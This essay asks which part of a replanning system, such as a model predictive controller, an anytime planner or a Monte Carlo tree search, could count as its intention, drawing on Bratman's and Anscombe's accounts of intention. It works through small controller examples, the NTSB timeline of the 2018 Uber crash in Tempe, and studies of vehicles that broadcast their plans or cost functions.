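# Which plan is the intention? Planners that replan at every step and search trees

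## What an intention does, and three kinds of planner that discard their plans

A planning system is a program that chooses what to do now by working out what could happen later. Such programs steer cars and drones, run chemical plants and play board games. Many of them discard nearly everything they work out. For example, ten times a second, the computer in a delivery cart crossing a car park finds the best sequence of 100 steering and speed commands for the next ten seconds. It sends the first command to the wheels, deletes the other 99 and plans again from the cart's new position. After ten seconds, it has produced 100 plans and completed none of them, and the wheels have received 100 of the 10,000 commands, one from each plan.

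A pedestrian in the cart's way might ask what it intends to do. Its current plan takes it past her on the left, but a tenth of a second later a new plan may take it past her on the right. An engineer could answer by describing the current plan, by naming the loading bay at the far end of the car park, or by saying that carts have no intentions. The first two answers locate the intention in different parts of the machine, and the third denies that there is one. Philosophers have argued for decades about what an intention is in people, and their arguments supply at least some standards for choosing between these answers.

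### What an intention for the future does

Much of the modern debate starts from the Stanford philosopher Michael Bratman. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman (1987) treated intentions as elements of partial plans, which people settle in outline and fill in as they go. Suppose someone decides in the morning to go to the Tanner library later in the day. Bratman noted that such an intention controls conduct, has inertia, and serves as an input to further reasoning about what to do. Sinhababu (2013) quotes these three observations in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* but disputes Bratman's explanation of them.

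An intention's control over action is the easiest of its roles to see. Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* gives the example of a man who plans to take a cab at six. When he sees that it is six, he normally at least tries to take one, without needing to decide again.

An intention gives a person problems to solve and rules out some of the solutions. The same man intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening, so he must work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. He has also planned to meet an old friend that afternoon, which rules out an afternoon limousine. He could take a cab or a bus after the meeting, and he weighs speed and convenience against cost only for those two. This reasoning reflects two demands, that a person's plans be consistent with each other and with what she believes, and that she work out the means to carry them out by the time she needs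 them.

Inertia matters most for the cart. An intention can be reconsidered, but the default is to leave it closed. Bratman imagines that he has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds at the door that the tickets cost more than he expected. If he would still choose the theatre after thinking again, his intention survives because his reasons for it survive. If he would switch, the gain might still be too small to justify the trouble of reopening the question and changing whatever he had arranged around it. In that case it can be reasonable for him to go to the theatre even though a decision from scratch would have sent him to the concert. This difference between what is reasonable given the intention and what he would decide from scratch is what Bratman means by the commitment in an intention. He adds that people rarely calculate whether to reopen a question. They rely on habits,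 which are reasonable if they serve the person well enough over the long run.

Bratman gives two reasons for having intentions. The first is that people are not "frictionless deliberators": thinking takes time, and settling some things early lets people act in hurried moments on decisions they made calmly. The second is that people need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. The first reason hardly applies to the cart, which comes close to being a frictionless deliberator because it can reconsider everything ten times a second. The second still applies however fast the cart replans, because the pedestrian needs to know which side to stand on.

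On an older view of intention, the cart looks much more like a person. Bratman quotes the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that a present intention about the future is "like an interim report". It is a judgement of what is best given what the agent now believes, and the agent has no general reason to act on it if those beliefs turn out to be wrong. This describes the plan in the cart's memory almost exactly. Bratman thinks the comparison is misleading for people because it hides the pressure to keep intentions stable.

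Sinhababu also resists giving stability a special place in his account of intention. He takes an intention to be a desire combined with a belief about how to further it, ready to produce the behaviour without more reasoning when the right situation arises. He argues that we need no special explanation for why people don't keep reconsidering their intentions, since they don't keep reconsidering their beliefs either. In his example, Tanya wavers between vodka and tequila several times as she walks from her table to the bar, and he takes her intention to change each time. On this view, the cart could have an intention to pass on the left that lasts a tenth of a second. For Bratman, resistance to reconsideration is a defining feature of intention, so the cart only made a calculation about seconds two to ten and never had an intention about them. Sinhababu's explanation works well when an intention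 persists because nothing has disturbed the agent. It explains less when the agent can see a slightly better option and still doesn't reconsider, which is the case a designer of planners has to decide about.

In *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, Makowski (2016) distinguishes inertia from stability, in contrast to Bratman's early usage. Inertia is a passive tendency to stay the same unless something intervenes. Stability is broader, and a system can achieve it through constant activity. If the cart recomputes its plan fifty times and gets "pass on the left" every time, the plan is stable but has no inertia.

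Computer scientists adopted Bratman's view early. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and resource-bounded practical reasoning*, sketched an artificial agent in which a major purpose of plans is to limit how much more reasoning the agent must do. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, expressed the idea in logic and defined an agent's commitment by the conditions under which it may drop a goal. The cart's designers instead made planning that required little enough computation to repeat.

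### Desires, predictions, and what one is doing now

A person who knows she doesn't have time today to both play basketball and finish a paper can want to do both without error, but she makes a mistake if she intends to do both. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, uses this demand that intentions be consistent to distinguish them from ordinary desires. His example of two linked video games relies on the same demand.

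Ordinary speakers also distinguish desire from intention. In *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, Malle and Knobe (2001) found that in sentences from a database of news text, the object of "intend", "plan" and "decide" referred to the agent in 98 per cent of cases, compared with 63 per cent for "want", "wish" and "hope". They also gave students short stories with the verbs missing. When buying high-risk stock was the result of Beth's thinking about her money troubles, 89 per cent chose an intention verb, but 30 per cent did so when she was still worrying about losing her money.

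These figures describe how English speakers classify states of mind, so they can't establish what intentions are. But they suggest where someone unfamiliar with a planner would look for its desires and intentions. The planner's objective (the cost or reward function it optimizes) is an input to the computation and mostly scores states of the world, so it resembles a desire. The output is a sequence of the planner's own actions, which resembles an intention.

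Intentions also differ from predictions, although the two can be worded alike. "I'm going to miss the train" is usually a prediction, and "I'm going to take the train" is usually an intention. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) distinguished them by how the speaker would justify the remark, giving evidence for a prediction but reasons for acting if it was an intention. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, her test is that a remark about one's own future expresses an intention if a certain question "Why?" applies to it.

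Her best-known illustration is a man who goes round a shop with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical, but if both say butter and the man has bought margarine, the shopper's mistake is in what he bought and the detective's is in what he wrote. The cart's plan looks like both lists, because the computer works out the commands together with the positions they should produce. When the cart departs from the plan, though, an engineer may see neither kind of mistake, because the computer has simply made a new plan.

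Marušić and Schwenkler connect intention and prediction more closely. In *Intending is Believing*, they hold that to intend something is to believe that one will do it, and that practical reasoning makes this belief rational. If they are right, and the cart usually ends up departing from the rest of its plan (everything after the command about to go to the wheels), there is strong reason to doubt that it intends the rest.

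The intentions discussed so far concern the future. People also act with an intention now, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) divides the subject into intention for the future, the intention with which someone acts, and intentional action. Anscombe's example is a man working a pump. If we ask why he is moving his arm, the answer is that he is pumping water. If we ask why he is pumping, the answer is that he is doing it to replenish the house's water supply. Each answer redescribes what he is already doing or gives his purpose, and neither needs to mention an earlier decision. Bratman calls an intention to start the car later today future-directed and an intention to start it now present-directed. He begins with future-directed intentions because they show most clearly what plans do, whereas Anscombe began with the action.

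Pacherie, in *Control*, objects that Bratman's order of treatment leaves present-directed intentions with almost no function except to pass on the force of earlier ones. She gives them a function of their own, guiding and monitoring a movement while it happens. She also cites experiments that complicate this account in a way relevant to machines. In one, people reached for a target that sometimes jumped after the hand had set off, and their hands began to correct more than 300 milliseconds before they called out that they had noticed. In another, people told to stop if the target jumped still kept correcting for at least 200 milliseconds. When the experimenters instead swapped the colours of two targets, people told to stop made no such automatic corrections.

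In Pacherie's explanation, the top level of a hierarchy represents the whole action and its goal, and the levels below it choose and tune the movements. An error reaches a higher level only when the levels below can't correct it. One could describe the cart in the same way, treating its ten recalculations a second as corrections within a single intention to cross the car park. That description requires something above the recalculation to stay the same, which in the cart would have to be the destination or the objective, because the plan keeps changing.

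### Three planners

The method in the cart is model predictive control (MPC). It needs a model f, which gives the next state from the present state and a command, and a cost for each stretch of driving. At every step the controller measures the present state x₀ and searches for the commands u₀, u₁, …, u_(N−1) that minimize

ℓ(x₀, u₀) + ℓ(x₁, u₁) + … + ℓ(x_(N−1), u_(N−1)) + V(x_N),

where each later state follows from the model: x_(k+1) = f(x_k, u_k). N is the horizon, the number of steps the controller looks ahead (a hundred for the cart). The term ℓ charges each step for whatever the designers dislike, such as swerving or coming too near a person, and V, the terminal cost, stands for everything that happens after the horizon ends. The minimizing sequence is the current plan. The controller applies u₀, measures again, moves the horizon forward by one step and solves the new problem. The rest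 of the plan never reaches the wheels, though engineers often have the solver start its next search from it.

An anytime planner finds a usable plan early and keeps improving it until something stops it. For example, a planner for a robot crossing a cluttered workshop might scatter random points over the free floor, join neighbouring points that have a clear line between them, and report a route as soon as a chain of points reaches the far door. The first route may take a long detour round a bench. The planner keeps adding points and replaces its route whenever it finds a shorter one, so the robot might have one plan after a fifth of a second and a better one after two seconds. Many replacements only cut a corner, but occasionally a new point opens a gap on the other side of the bench and the best route switches to that side. The route the robot follows therefore depends on when planning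 stops, and the planner discards its earlier routes before the robot has moved.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which many game-playing programs use, grows a tree of possible futures from the present position. Each simulation starts at the root and takes the move with the highest score at every level. A common score for a move a is Q(a) + c√(ln N / n(a)), where Q(a) is the action value, the average result of the simulations that have passed through the move; n(a) is its visit count, the number of those simulations; N is the total visit count for the position; and c is a constant. The second term is large for moves with few visits, so the search keeps returning to neglected moves, while most simulations still go through promising ones. At the edge of the tree the program adds a new position, estimates its value by playing the game out quickly or using a learned evaluation, and updates the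 averages and counts back up to the root. When the time is up it plays one move, often the one with the most visits. After the opponent's reply it may keep the part of the tree below the new position, but it discards the rest.

### What could count as the intention

The three methods leave different things behind, but together they give a fairly short list of candidates for the system's intention.

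- The next action, meaning the one command or move that the system is about to carry out.
- The current plan, which includes all the later actions that the system will probably replace.
- One branch of a search tree. The natural choice is the principal variation, the line found by following the preferred move at each level, with the opponent's expected replies included.
- The visit counts, or the whole tree. A move with 600 visits out of 1,000 and a rival with 350 describe a system that leans one way, and a single branch leaves the leaning out.
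- A locked portion of the plan, if the designers have put some stretch of it beyond the planner's power to reopen. The cart has no such stretch.
- The policy, a rule that gives an action (or probabilities over actions) for every situation. The cart's computer stores no table of this sort. Its procedure defines one all the same, since for any state one could ask which first command the solver would return.
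- The objective.
- Nothing at all.

Someone can accept the last entry without thinking that machines have no minds. Some philosophers who follow Anscombe deny that even human intentions are inner states. On their view, to intend to go home is to be already under way towards going home, however faintly, and no part of the traveller is the intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty for them. Someone who means to walk home by the shortest route and takes a wrong turn is no longer on that route, and it is hard to explain what he is aiming at without mentioning something he has in mind. When a cart drifts off course, an engineer can inspect its objective and current plan, which are similar to something in mind, but whether either should be called an intention is still open.

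### Five questions to put to a candidate

In Bratman's traveller, a single state controls the trip to the airport, resists second thoughts and shapes the rest of the weekend. A planner may not have one part that does all three jobs, so it is better to ask about each job separately. Each of the following sections asks only the questions relevant to its case.

1. Does the candidate cause the act? The way to find out is to change it, leave the rest of the machine alone and see whether the behaviour changes. The moment of the change makes a difference. If an engineer erases the cart's last ninety-nine commands after the solver has finished, the wheels turn just as they would have done. If she forbids, before the solver starts, a turn that would come in second six, the first command may come out differently, because the solver picks all hundred together.

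2. Does it persist? A plan can last because something protects it, or because every new computation happens to return it. Only protection amounts to commitment in the sense of this subject, which is the resistance of an adopted plan to being reopened when a slightly better option appears. To tell the cases apart one has to supply the slightly better option.

3. Does it constrain later planning? The traveller's plan to meet his friend struck the afternoon limousine off the list before any weighing began. If a solver merely starts its search from the old plan, it may be more likely to find something similar, but no option has become inadmissible.

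4. Does it forecast what the system will do? The pedestrian cares about this more than about anything else on the list. It can't be enough by itself, since the detective's record could match the shopping perfectly, and someone who has watched the cart for a month might predict it better than its own current plan does.

5. Does it stay the same when only the solver or the computing budget changes? Two programs can minimize the same cost and send the same commands to the wheels, one by writing out a sequence of actions and the other by looking up a rule. If the supposed intention exists in only one of them, it may be an accident of bookkeeping. The same worry arises if a tree search picks the same move after 1,000 simulations and after 10,000 but follows it with a different principal variation. This question doesn't come from Bratman, and his theory gives some reason to distrust it. He holds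 that people have intentions partly because they can't think fast enough to do without them. If that is right, a change in the computing budget is just the sort of change that could give a system intentions or take them away.

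## A controller that replans while it passes an obstacle

A controller's current plan seems like a good forecast because one computation produces all its commands, using one model and one cost function. To predict what the cart will do a second from now, one could read the later commands in the plan. Two examples small enough to check by hand show when this works and what would make the rest of the plan more than a forecast.

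### The loop and what it keeps

The planned command u_(i|k) is the one that the plan made at step k assigns to step k + i, while u_k is the command the controller actually applies at step k. At every step, the controller solves the MPC problem from the measured state, usually under constraints such as a maximum steering angle and a ban on positions inside the obstacle. It applies the first command of the solution, so u_k = u_(0|k). It then shifts the solution by dropping that command, moving the others up one place and adding a new one at the end.

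If the system will carry out the rest of each plan, then the second command in one plan, u_(1|k), should equal the first command in the next, u_(0|k+1).

The shifted solution gives the solver a starting guess, which engineers call a warm start. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026) describes it as a numerical aid. If the problem has one best answer and the solver always finds it, the starting guess affects only how long the search takes. But real solvers often have time for only a few iterations, and an obstacle divides the good solutions into two groups, one on each side. A solver that improves its guess by small changes tends to stay on the side where it began. Lee therefore distinguishes the ideal controller, whose command depends only on the measured state, from the one that runs on the machine, whose command also depends on stored trajectories.

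The old plan can also serve as a backup. With an exact model and suitable conditions on where plans may end, the shifted plan satisfies all the constraints of the next problem, so the controller always has at least one admissible plan. Lee lists a verified remaining plan among the possible fallbacks when the solver fails or misses its deadline. If the controller uses that fallback, the plan's later commands do reach the wheels.

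A planner that replans at every step normally replaces each plan long before the car reaches the end of it. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) specifies an MPC planner for German motorways that receives new data every 50 milliseconds and predictions of other traffic for the next six seconds. In the time one prediction covers, 120 updates arrive.

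### A two-step plan that the controller doesn't follow

Suppose a car is a distance x from the centre of its lane, and each command u moves it sideways by u, so x_(k+1) = x_k + u_k. The cost of each step is x² + u², the terminal cost is x², and the horizon is two steps. The car starts at x = 1.

The plan is easiest to find by working backwards. If the first command takes the car to x₁, the second must minimize u₁² + (x₁ + u₁)², so u₁ = −x₁/2. The cost from x₁ onwards is then 1.5x₁². The first command must therefore minimize u₀² + 1.5(1 + u₀)², which gives u₀ = −0.6. This takes the car to 0.4, so the plan is −0.6 followed by −0.2.

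The controller applies −0.6. The model is perfect and nothing disturbs the car, so the next measurement is exactly 0.4. The controller solves the same kind of problem from there, and the first command is −0.6 × 0.4 = −0.24, while the old plan had −0.2 for this step.

Both numbers are correct. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) states the principle of optimality informally: the tail of an optimal sequence is optimal for the tail of the problem. At 0.4, −0.2 would still be the best choice if only one command were left. But the horizon has moved, so the controller has two commands left and solves a different problem. The same thing happens at every later step, and the car always applies a command a fifth larger than the one the previous plan had for that moment.

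Lee recommends monitoring the gap between each new state estimate and the previous plan's prediction of that state, because a large gap can reveal a poor model. Here the plan predicted 0.4 and the car is at 0.4, so the gap is zero. Monitoring it would reveal no problem, even though the controller has just departed from its plan.

The controller also does better by departing from its plan. Starting from x = 1, the total cost of all future steps is about 1.619 if it replans at every step and 1.625 if it carries out both commands before planning again. The best possible total is about 1.618. The gain from replanning at every step is tiny, but it is worth having if replanning requires no extra resources.

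### When the plan and the path agree

The disagreement comes from the terminal cost. Suppose it is px² instead of x². Working backwards one step changes the weight from p to 1 + p/(1 + p), a special case of what Gammelli and colleagues call the Riccati recursion. Starting from 1, the weights are 1.5, 1.6, 1.615 and so on, approaching the value that the recursion leaves unchanged. That value satisfies p² = p + 1, so it is about 1.618. It also gives the true cost of the remaining future, because 1.618x² is the lowest total cost any controller can achieve from x over an unlimited number of steps.

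With this weight in the terminal cost, the plan from x = 1 is −0.618, then −0.236. The first command takes the car to 0.382, where replanning gives −0.618 × 0.382 = −0.236. The plans now agree at every step. Lee gives the general result for linear systems with quadratic costs and no constraints. If the terminal cost is the true cost of the infinite future, all the plan's commands follow the same rule, however short the horizon.

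Whether the system carries out the rest of its plan can therefore depend on one weight, which the designer chose to summarize the future. This matters if Marušić and Schwenkler are right that to intend to do something is to believe one will do it. An engineer who knows that the weight is 1 has good reason to expect −0.24 rather than −0.2, and a controller that could represent its own workings would too.

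Even in the accurate case, with an exact solver, overwriting the second command after planning doesn't change the car's movement, just as erasing the cart's last ninety-nine commands didn't change the cart's. The better terminal cost makes the rest of the plan a reliable forecast of the car's actions, but not a cause of them. The rule "apply −0.618 times the distance" generates every entry in the plan and every action, so the policy would explain their agreement at least as well as the stored list does.

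Grüne (2021), in *Dissipativity and optimal control*, calls the individual plans "predictions" and the path that the system takes the "closed-loop solution". If the controller could solve the infinite-horizon problem at each step, applying the first command every time would be optimal. Cutting the horizon short introduces an error, which one of his examples illustrates. The state doubles at each step unless the controller pushes back, so x_(k+1) = 2x_k + u_k. The controller minimizes the sum of u² while keeping the state between −2 and 2. In the long run, the sum is smallest if the state stays near zero, where small pushes are enough. But near the end of a finite plan, the controller can reduce the sum by easing off and letting the state drift to the limit. Without a terminal condition, all the predictions end at 2.

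The controller never carries out that drift. With a five-step horizon and a start at 2, the actual state settles at about 0.19. From there, each plan keeps the state at 0.19 for one step and then moves it to 0.28, 0.51, 1.01 and 2. At the next step the state is still 0.19, so the controller computes the same plan again, with the drift postponed by one step. The plan is as stable as possible in Makowski's sense, since every recomputation returns it, but the system never carries out most of it. A plan that comes back unchanged at every step therefore needn't be an intention, or even a good forecast. In Grüne's example, requiring each plan to end at zero removes the drift, and the actual state then converges to zero.

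Repeating a task can also make a controller's actual path match its plan. *Learning Model Predictive Control for Periodic Repetitive Tasks* (2019) considers a controller that repeats the same cycle and must end each plan in a set built from its earlier runs. The paper proves that, once the behaviour has converged, the planned and actual trajectories are the same. All these results assume that the world follows the model, so a gust of wind can still make the actual path differ from the planned one.

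### Three plans and one action

Now suppose there is an obstacle in the middle of the lane. Passing it on the left carries a penalty of 10 + e and passing it on the right carries a penalty of 10 − e, where e is a small quantity that the car estimates from its sensors, such as the difference in clearance between the two sides. Time away from the centre of the lane also carries a penalty, so the best plan on either side is to drive straight and swerve as late as possible. The car measures e three times before it has to swerve.

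| Step | Measured e | Cost of left | Cost of right | Planned side | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 10.2 | 9.8 | right | straight |
| 2 | −0.1 | 9.9 | 10.1 | left | straight |
| 3 | 0.1 | 10.1 | 9.9 | right | straight |

The plan changes sides twice while the car holds a steady course. The choice of side doesn't affect these three actions, even indirectly. If an engineer forbids the right-hand side before the solver starts at step 1, the plan changes to the left and the wheels still point straight ahead. All the plans share "straight, then round the obstacle", and someone who wanted to attribute an intention at this stage could reasonably attribute only that.

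*Profile-Anchored Control* (2026) gives general conditions under which a change of plan does not show in the action. Its controller follows a curve that assigns a speed to each position, and it may need a new curve when the target moves or an obstacle appears. According to the paper, the switch is invisible in the command if the new curve passes through the machine's current position and speed and requires the acceleration it is already applying. The car's left and right plans meet the same conditions because they start from the same state with the same command. Engineers have good reason to want such smooth switches, but they make it impossible to tell from the movement which plan the controller is following until the plans diverge.

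### Does one number create an intention?

Suppose the designer adds a penalty s for planning to pass on a different side from the previous plan. At step 2, passing on the right still has a cost of 10.1, but passing on the left now has a cost of 9.9 + s. If s is above 0.2, the plan stays on the right. At step 3, the right has the lower cost even without the penalty, so both reversals disappear.

Many controllers penalize abrupt changes in the command, but Lee notes that they must measure the first change from the command the machine last applied, not from a planned command it never executed. In the example every applied command is "straight", so that penalty would have no effect on the reversals. The new penalty is unusual because it ties the controller to something it has only planned, and it requires the controller to store the side it planned to take.

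The stored side can affect what the car does. Suppose s is 0.25 and, at step 4, the car must finally swerve and measures e = −0.05. Going left has a cost of 9.95 and going right 10.05, so the original controller would go left. With "right" in memory, the cost of going left rises to 10.2 and the car goes right. If an engineer changes the stored word to "left" just before the solver starts, the car goes left. The stored side now causes the swerve and persists when the other side is slightly better, whereas the second command in the two-step example did neither. The car still switches if the other side's advantage is large enough. At e = −0.2, the cost of going left is lower by 0.4 before s is added, so the car goes left. Bratman's theatregoer behaves similarly when he goes in despite the price but would leave if it were high enough.

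Two other designs produce the same three plans without any penalty. One averages its measurements, so its estimates of e are 0.2, then 0.05, then about 0.07, all of which favour the right. The other uses a weak solver that starts from the old plan and never finds the route on the left. The sequence "right, right, right" is therefore not enough to distinguish these controllers from the one with the penalty.

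We can distinguish the three controllers by giving each the exact value e = −0.05 and having its solver try both sides. The averaging controller goes left, because only its estimate had kept it on the right. The controller with the weak solver also goes left, because its search now includes the better route. Only the controller with the penalty stays on the right, so only its plan has commitment in the sense that the controller keeps to it even when the search includes a better option.

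One could reasonably object that this isn't commitment. With s included, the right has a cost of 10.05 and the left 10.2, so the controller is still minimizing its objective. The strength of this objection depends on what s represents. If changing sides causes real problems, perhaps because passengers have braced themselves or other vehicles have received the plan, then the controller is simply accounting for them. If the designer added s only to stop the switching back and forth, the controller gives up a small advantage each time in return for steadier behaviour over many trips. Bratman defends human habits of not reconsidering on similar grounds. The program is the same in both cases, so the code alone doesn't show which description is right.

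The penalty also fails to supply some of what Bratman expects of an intention. A person who has decided to go right can stop thinking about the left, but this controller saves no effort because it still evaluates both sides at every step. The stored side also doesn't lead it to prepare for the manoeuvre or rule out any other plan. Many thermostats have a similar feature. They switch the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, and between those temperatures they keep doing whatever they were doing, but few people would say that they intend to heat the house. The most defensible conclusion is that s creates a commitment to a side, which is one part of an intention, and so makes the side a better candidate for the intention than the rest of the plan.

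Engineers already treat choices of this sort as intentions when they model other people. Conrad and Schildbach mention that engineers commonly represent another driver's intention as a "mode", such as keeping or changing lanes. In their design, a separate module sends the planner a desired lane, and the planner keeps the car in its current lane if the change would be unsafe or impossible. But the module sends its choice again every 50 milliseconds, so putting the choice in a separate module doesn't by itself protect it from revision.

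### Consistency between successive plans

Recent work in robotics treats reversals like the car's as a practical problem. *IntentVLA* (2026) studies robot arms whose learned controller outputs a short sequence of actions at a time. Two successive sequences may each be sensible but belong to different ways of doing the task, such as reaching round an object from opposite sides. The paper calls the choice between these ways a short-horizon intent. Nobody can observe this intent directly, so the paper measures how much successive sequences differ where they overlap in time. Giving the controller its recent camera images reduced the difference. The robot could still use different methods on different occasions, but it was less likely to change method halfway through.

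This is a useful measure of whether a robot dithers, but it can't distinguish commitment from a steady estimate. The averaging car and the car with the penalty would get the same score. Recent images may help because the robot can see in them which method it has already begun. In that case, its past actions are enough to maintain the choice, without a separate state.

*Revisiting Replanning from Scratch* (2025) defends planners that keep no memory of their earlier routes. In its setting, a robot discovers obstacles as it moves and plans a complete new path each time. The paper argues that if each path is close enough to optimal, the robot will avoid switching back and forth between different ways round the obstacles, even without an explicit term for consistency. This is plausible when the switching comes from poor solutions. But the car in the example solved each of its problems perfectly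 and switched because the measurements changed, so a better solver wouldn't have helped it.

Replanning can also change what a system does next, as it did in the two-step example. *ReHoPER* (2026) applies the receding horizon to a language model that answers a hard question by working through intermediate ones. At each step the model plans the next two questions, then replans once it has an answer to the first. *ReHoPER* compares the second question in the old plan with the question the model generated next. The two often differed, though less often where the work had become routine information extraction. Here a change of plan is mostly a sign that the method is working, since each answer gives the model new information to plan with. Penalizing such changes might well make the model perform worse, even though its plans would be more consistent.

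### The plan to steer round the pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running an automated driving system developed by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. The system began with a mapped route and kept updating its motion plan as it detected objects, so it replanned as it went, whether or not it used MPC. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline from the car's own data, in seconds before impact:

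- **5.6:** Radar detects the pedestrian and the system classifies her as a vehicle. Over the next three seconds the classification changes repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other", and then to "bicycle".
- **1.5:** The system classifies her as "other", predicts that she will stay where she is, partly in the car's lane, and generates a plan to pass to her right. The plan remains valid for the next two data points.
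- **1.2:** The system classifies her as a bicycle fully in the car's path. The plan, now 0.3 seconds old, is no longer possible. A one-second period of "action suppression" begins.
- **0.2:** The suppression ends. The system starts a plan for a gradual slowdown and sounds an alert.
- **0.02:** The operator takes the steering wheel, at 39 mph.

The main reason to doubt that the car intended to go round her is that the timeline shows no steering under the plan. The system had a description of the manoeuvre for 0.3 seconds, but nothing in the timeline indicates that the description guided the car. The plan's short life doesn't rule out an intention on Sinhababu's view, which allows intentions to be very brief. Even on Bratman's view, the fact that the system dropped the plan doesn't count against it, because a person must also give up an intention that she finds she can't carry out. A switching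 penalty should not have preserved a route that was no longer there.

A different plan was controlling the car's speed. By 1.5 seconds before impact the car had begun to slow. The NTSB attributes this to a right turn at the next junction, though an onlooker might have thought the car was reacting to the pedestrian. The system had generated a deceleration plan for the turn 3.6 seconds before impact, and kept it while the classifications of the pedestrian changed. If any plan in the car was an intention at that moment, the plan for the turn is a much better candidate than the plan to pass her.

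The action suppression was also a form of inertia, though it did not protect a plan. Uber had introduced it to keep false alarms from causing violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. The system withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Bratman would have us judge such habits over the long run, and a rule against reacting at once can be sensible over thousands of journeys. Here, however, the delay used up most of the 1.2 seconds left before the crash. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

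Each time the classification changed, the system also stopped using the pedestrian's earlier positions to predict her path, which is one reason it never predicted that path correctly. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when the object is reclassified. This change resembles the averaging car's solution more than the switching penalty, because it makes the plan steadier by improving the estimate behind it, without making it harder for the planner to change course.

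## Vehicles that publish their intentions

Engineers can build a controller without deciding which part of it is the intention, but they must choose something to send if they want the vehicle to tell others what it intends. They have chosen at least three different things: the current plan, the objective, and a region that the vehicle will stay inside.

*Intent-Aware Autonomous Driving* (Mahajan and Zhang, 2023) describes a standard from SAE, the Society of Automotive Engineers, that distinguishes status-sharing from intent-sharing. A vehicle that shares its status transmits what it currently observes. A vehicle that shares its intent transmits information about its future actions to help the receiver decide what to do. The receiver needn't accept the information, and the sender follows its planned trajectory however the receiver responds. The definition doesn't specify exactly what the message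 must contain.

### Sending the current plan

A car that runs MPC has already computed a plan, so sharing it takes little extra computation. In *Mitigating Degradation Attacks in Cooperative Autonomous Driving via Intention Sharing*, Gupta, Ard and colleagues (2026) had each car broadcast the accelerations, speeds and positions in its current plan. They call this sequence the car's "short-term driving intention". Each message contains 32 points half a second apart, so it covers 16 seconds, and the car sends a new message 20 times a second. About 320 successive messages can therefore cover the same moment. If every message contains an intention, the car may have had about 320 intentions for that moment by the time it arrives, and the scheme doesn't require any two of them to match.

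The experiment tested whether a following car can use these messages when they arrive late. A real electric car under computer control drove along a 230-metre test lane behind a car that existed only in a traffic simulator. The simulated car sped up and slowed down according to a scaled-down part of a standard US driving cycle, and its messages reached the real car through real radio equipment. A second configuration had three cars, with the real one in the middle. In each configuration, Gupta and colleagues ran 13 scenarios with delays of up to two seconds, which began at different points in the drive. They compared three controllers for the following car:

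- The status-sharing controller receives only the leader's position, speed and acceleration. It assumes that the acceleration will stay the same until the leader stops or reaches its maximum speed.
- The intention-sharing controller uses the leader's published plan instead of this extrapolation, and treats the plan as if the leader had just sent it.
- The delay-aware controller also reads the time at which the leader sent the plan and skips the points that have already passed. If the message is two seconds old, it skips four points and uses the other 28. For the last four steps of its own horizon, it assumes that the leader has stopped.

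All three controllers treat the leader's future as uncertain. They require a safe gap with a probability of about 99 per cent at the start of the horizon and relax this requirement at each later step, so that uncertainty about the distant future doesn't make the car follow too far behind.

The results compare each controller with its own performance when messages arrived on time. The change in speed-tracking error ranged from −9.3 to 92.9 per cent with status-sharing, from 0.01 to 4.8 per cent with intention-sharing, and from −14.8 to 1.3 per cent with the delay-aware controller. A negative figure means that the car tracked slightly better than in the run without delay. The status-sharing controller crashed in seven trials in each configuration, while the other two never crashed. A crash means that the measured gap to a simulated car fell below the minimum.

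However, delay increased the delay-aware controller's control effort, a measure of how hard it accelerates and brakes, more than that of the other controllers. The increase was up to 109.4 per cent, compared with 101.6 per cent for status-sharing and 76 per cent for plain intention-sharing. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the controller's cautious assumption that the leader stops where the message ends.

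A published plan is useful because it still covers part of the future when it arrives late. A message two seconds old still covers the next 14 seconds. Gupta and colleagues describe this as replacing a need for fresh messages with a need for accurate predictions. They warn that a message gives the motion planned when the leader sent it and "may become inaccurate after replanning or disturbances". In the two-step example, replanning alone made the plan inaccurate. The leader in this experiment was following a prescribed speed profile, so it probably had little reason to revise its plans. Gupta and colleagues leave emergency manoeuvres, lane changes and junctions to later work.

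The study is therefore good evidence that a car's current plan can forecast its motion well enough for another car to follow it safely, but it gives no evidence that the car is committed to that plan. The controllers' cost function does not penalize departing from a published plan, so if the car finds a slightly better plan a twentieth of a second later, it adopts and broadcasts the new one.

### Sending the objective

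A plan shows the receiver where the sender expects to go, but not how the sender would respond if the receiver did something unexpected. This matters when two cars are heading for the same gap and the best move for each depends on what the other does. In *Intention Communication and Hypothesis Likelihood in Game-Theoretic Motion Planning* (Chahine, Firoozi and colleagues, 2022), each car therefore sends its cost function. In the paper's simulations, this function penalizes steering, acceleration and distance from a desired final state, which can include a lane and a speed.

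The receiver uses the cost functions to solve a game. It looks for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of trajectories, one for each car, such that no car could lower its own cost by changing only its own trajectory. The receiver carries out the first few steps of its own trajectory, observes what the others have done and solves the game again, so it also works with a receding horizon. In one overtaking simulation, a fast car comes up behind a slower one whose cost function favors moving to the right. If the fast car has received that cost function, it predicts that the slower car will move over, and keeps its speed. Otherwise, it assumes that the slower car will stay in the left lane, and gets stuck behind it.

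The cost functions in this study are more specific than most objectives, which makes them less like desires. "Reach the right lane at this speed" settles whether to change lanes, whereas "travel quickly and safely" doesn't. By the time the car sends its cost function, something has already made a choice, much as a separate module chooses the lane in Conrad and Schildbach's planner. The function is therefore a more plausible intention than a general objective. It may not last, though, because Chahine and colleagues' framework allows a car to send a new one whenever it replans.

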